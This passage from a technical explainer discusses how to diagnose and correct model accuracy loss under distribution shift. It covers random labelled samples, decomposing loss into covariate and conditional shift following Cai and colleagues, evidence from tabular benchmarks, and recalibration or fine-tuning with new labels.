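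Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that uses the importance-weighted error on the old labelled cases, which again assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged. In Town A, where people with back pain were more likely to answer the survey, this method estimated the error at 31% for a model whose true error was 55%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, the biased set and the unlabelled inputs determine accuracy in the population only if the assumptions about the shift also determine P(Y|X) there.

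### What 100 random labels can show

Suppose the developer picks 100 residents of Town A at random and finds out whether each has back pain. The model predicts back pain for everyone and is wrong for 55 of them. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.05, so the observed error rate of 0.55 is almost five standard errors above the 0.31 that the weighted survey implied. The result also rules out an error rate of 0.35, the lowest that any predictor based on age could achieve in this town.

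The developer can use the same 100 people to compare two models. A model that predicts back pain only for people over 50 would be wrong for about 35 of them. Its error rate is 0.20 lower than the other model's, with a standard error of 0.07, so the developer can be fairly confident that it is better, although the weighted survey favoured the other model.

To find the source of an unexpectedly high error, the developer needs more than the error itself and can compare the predicted and observed rates at each input. The observed rates here are those we would expect on average.

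| Age | People checked | Back pain rate in the survey | Back pain rate in the random sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Over 50 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

Age is the model's only input, so differences this large within each age group mean that P(Y|X) has changed. In both groups, the odds of back pain are three times as high in the survey as in the unbiased set, which is what selection on the label alone would produce. But this is weak evidence that the factor is the same in both groups, because with 50 people it could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.5 in either group.

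Most models have too many inputs for a table like this. Developers can instead group cases by a few important variables or by predicted probability, but errors in opposite directions within a group will cancel out. A two-sample test on inputs and labels together also responds to a change in P(X), so it does not solve the problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests cannot test conditional distributions directly.

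Unlabelled inputs become more useful once some labels are available. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) reports that, in simulations where only P(Y|X) changed, adding unlabelled data to a labelled sample made the change considerably easier to detect.

A hundred labels are too few when the outcome is rare. In the screening example, 2% of women have cancer, but the estimate from the reweighted sample is 1%. Among 100 random women, we would expect two cancers at the first rate and one at the second, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart. It takes about 800 women for the difference to reach two standard errors.

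### Why the labelled cases must be random

The calculation works only if the labelled cases represent the population. Suppose the developer sends a questionnaire to 100 random residents of Town A, and they reply at the same rates as in the original survey. About 57 people reply, of whom 16 or 17 have no back pain. The model's error among all those who reply is 29%, so the check appears to confirm the biased data.

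Even a few missing answers can leave the model's error rate uncertain. If 90 of the 100 people reply and the model is wrong for 50 of those 90, its error rate among all 100 could be between 50% and 60%. Visiting the last ten people may therefore be more useful than sending another hundred questionnaires.

The developer can select people at different rates, sampling more heavily where the model's predictions seem doubtful, as long as the selection probabilities are known. Weighting can then correct for them exactly. LaunchCast users' ratings of random songs were useful for the same reason, since the researchers controlled which songs each person heard.

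When labels are already missing for unknown reasons, statistical corrections need further assumptions, and their results are hard to check. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests estimators for this situation on records from intensive-care units. In one set of experiments, the researchers simulated the outcomes and the missing labels so they could compare each estimate with the true error.

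On a graph, the way the developer picks nodes matters even more. To estimate a model's error on one fixed graph, 100 nodes drawn independently at random give the usual standard error, even if the model tends to be wrong on neighbouring nodes together. But investigators often label a node and then its neighbours. Suppose they label ten clusters of ten nodes, and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the 100 labels are only as informative as about 27 independent ones. An observed error of 0.55 then has a standard error of 0.10 and is only about two standard errors above 0.35.

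Random selection also doesn't help much with predicting the error on other graphs, such as next year's network. Everything that makes this graph unusual affects all of its nodes, so their errors can be correlated. If the correlation between any two nodes' errors is just 0.02, the standard error can't fall below 0.07, however many nodes the developer labels.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

With labels from both sets, a developer can estimate how much of a fall in accuracy comes from P(X) and how much from P(Y|X). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a widely used method. Its main idea is to compare the model's losses under the two versions of P(Y|X) on the same inputs. For this they define a shared input distribution, which is high only where both sets have many cases:

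s(x) ∝ P_b(x) P_u(x) / (P_b(x) + P_u(x))

The method has five steps.

1. Measure the model's average loss on labelled cases from each set, leaving out the cases used for training.
2. Train a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input came from the unbiased set.
3. Weight each biased case by π(x) and each unbiased case by 1 − π(x), with an adjustment if the sets differ in size. Both sets then have the shared input distribution.
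4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each set.
5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

Unlike importance weights, these weights cannot become very large when the sets are of equal size, because they are probabilities. In Town A, 42% of the survey respondents and 50% of the residents are under 50, and the shared distribution has 46%. For the model that predicts back pain for everyone, the four averages are:

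| Cases | Error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 28.9% | |
| Survey, weighted to the shared ages | 29.9% | 1.0 points, due to P(X) |
| Town, weighted to the shared ages | 53.8% | 23.9 points, due to P(Y\|X) |
| Town | 55.0% | 1.2 points, due to P(X) |

The change in P(Y|X) therefore accounts for 92% of the increase in error. Reweighting by age could not have helped much.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. In one test, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia, leaving out education, to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. They also trained models on data with too many people aged 25 or under. Finally, they compared ordinary training with DANN on satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards, splitting the loss by the learned features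 Z instead of the inputs. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Test | P(X) or P(Z), biased set to shared | P(Y\|X) or P(Y\|Z) | P(X) or P(Z), shared to unbiased set |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
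| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Each result suggests a different remedy. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When the training data had too many young people, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When it had no older people, the developer needed new data about them.

The satellite results are direct evidence from real data that alignment can reduce one source of loss while increasing another. DANN reduced the loss due to P(Z) from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss due to P(Y|Z) rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total hardly changed.

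### Where the split is unreliable

The method can compare P(Y|X) only where the sets overlap. In the test with no older people in the training data, the estimate of zero for P(Y|X) applies only to younger people. The method counts the model's errors on older people as an effect of P(X), whatever their cause. Cai and colleagues say the split is invalid if the sets do not overlap at all.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proposes comparing the label distributions at pairs of different points, one from each set, so the sets need not overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also replaces the usual definition of a change in P(Y|X) where the sets do not overlap. Both measures make the comparison possible by changing its meaning. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of interleaved points, pairing each point with its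 neighbour would give the largest possible difference in labels, even though covariate shift holds.

The estimate can also be zero even though P(Y|X) changed, if the loss rises for some inputs and falls for others. After a similar split, *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) therefore searches for subgroups where performance fell sharply. The user has to set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum fall in performance to look for.

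Some methods do not estimate the effect of P(Y|X) separately. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit-risk models, tests whether covariate shift or a change in the mix of customers explains a fall in performance, then attributes the rest of the fall to the model. Any error in the earlier steps, including badly estimated weights, is therefore attributed to the model too.

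### How common conditional shift is

In their 2023 study of tabular data, Liu and colleagues used Cai and colleagues' method to split the losses of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on the seven transfers they examined most closely. The data covered income, house moves and health insurance from the US census, as well as traffic accidents and taxi journeys.

| Prediction task | Training data | Test data | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
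|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
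| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

They report that changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The paper's introduction gives 80%. The number of pairs with losses that large is also unclear, because 169 is the total number of pairs in the six natural settings, including any with smaller losses.

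Looking only at large losses probably makes changes in P(Y|X) seem more common than they are. A flexible model such as XGBoost can often cope with a change in P(X) if it has seen enough similar cases, so covariate shift may be common without causing much harm. The study is better evidence about what causes serious failures on tabular data than about how often each distribution changes.

The last two rows show that changes in P(X) can account for most of the loss. The researchers created the age shift, but the change between 2010 and 2017 was natural. P(X) also explained the whole loss for the ordinary satellite model. Benchmarks can't be used to measure how common this is, because their designers choose the shifts. In *Ego4OOD*, for example, Vaseqi and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited changes in P(Y|X) when building a benchmark from wearable-camera videos. Splitting the videos by location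 still changed the label proportions.

More recent studies also find mixtures. Reddy and colleagues (2025) reported changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) in all eight tabular tasks they tested. However, most of their estimates for P(Y|X) are near 2, which is more than their measure allows for a yes-or-no label, so the estimates don't show how large that change is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and classified four as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture. This classification is rough because it relies on summary statistics such as the change in accuracy, which a change in P(X) can also affect.

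In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two social science projects in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and education. The adjustment did not reliably bring the predictions closer to the actual results, and the 95% prediction intervals contained those results less than 95% of the time.

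Yet when Jin and colleagues measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. These findings are compatible. Suppose people's characteristics explain 4% of the variation in an outcome. A covariate shift that moves the predicted outcome by 0.2 of its own standard deviation then moves the average outcome by only 0.04 of the outcome's standard deviation. A conditional shift half as large, 0.1 on the same kind of scale, moves it by about 0.10.

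Developers could use this pattern to estimate a rough limit on conditional shift without labels. But Jin and colleagues restrict it to settings like these projects, where researchers tried to repeat the same procedure but differed in many small, accidental ways. A survey that attracts people with back pain introduces a different kind of bias.

### Using the labels to improve the model

The simplest use of new labels is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its output probabilities. In Town A, the developer could divide all the odds by a single factor. The 100 random labels give an estimate of 3 for this factor, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 4.5, and almost any value in that range gives the right prediction for both age groups.

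Recalibration needs few labels because it estimates only one correction factor. If the developer instead divided the town into ten age groups and estimated each group's rate from ten people, the estimate of a true rate of 0.3 would have a standard error of 0.14. With a single correction factor, the standard error would be about 0.04, as long as the factor is the same at every age and the survey is large.

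A single factor cannot correct a relation that has reversed, as in the two graphs with swapped links. There the developer would also have to let recalibration reverse the order of the predictions, which would raise accuracy from 3% to 97%. No form of recalibration can separate two cases if the model gives them the same probability.

Fine-tuning continues training on the new labels, so it can change how the model combines its inputs. It has more parameters to estimate, so it is more likely to overfit a small sample. Updating only the final layer is a compromise that suits cases like the digit experiment of Johansson and colleagues, where DANN's features had kept the necessary information but the classifier used them wrongly.

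Combining the two sets uses all the labels, but pooling them with equal weights may leave the model's predictions unchanged. In Town A, 135 of the 240 younger survey respondents have back pain, as do 15 of the 50 younger people in the random sample. The pooled rate is 150/290 = 0.52, so the model still predicts back pain for younger people. The prediction changes only if each random case counts for more than 1.5 survey cases. The best weight depends on how much P(Y|X) differs between the two sets, which the developer has to estimate from the same small random sample.

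Which cases the developer labels also matters. For the transfer from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues used labelled data from both places to find the people for whom P(Y|X) differed most, mainly graduates in business, legal and educational jobs. Adding 250 labelled cases from this group to the 20,000 from California improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. A sample chosen this way is useful for training but would give a misleading estimate of overall error.

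New labels can also help researchers find a missing input. The researchers suspected that language mattered in those jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency as an input. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1 with the same method. Adding this input made no significant difference in South Dakota, even though Liu and colleagues attributed 65% of the loss there to a change in P(Y|X).

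Finally, labels from the population can help developers choose between models. Liu and colleagues found that selecting settings this way substantially improved tree-based models and methods that train for the worst case. But developers need a separate random sample to measure the chosen model's error, because it will tend to look too low on the labels used to choose it. If 200 models all had a true error of 35% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would appear to have an error of about 22% on 100 labelled cases.
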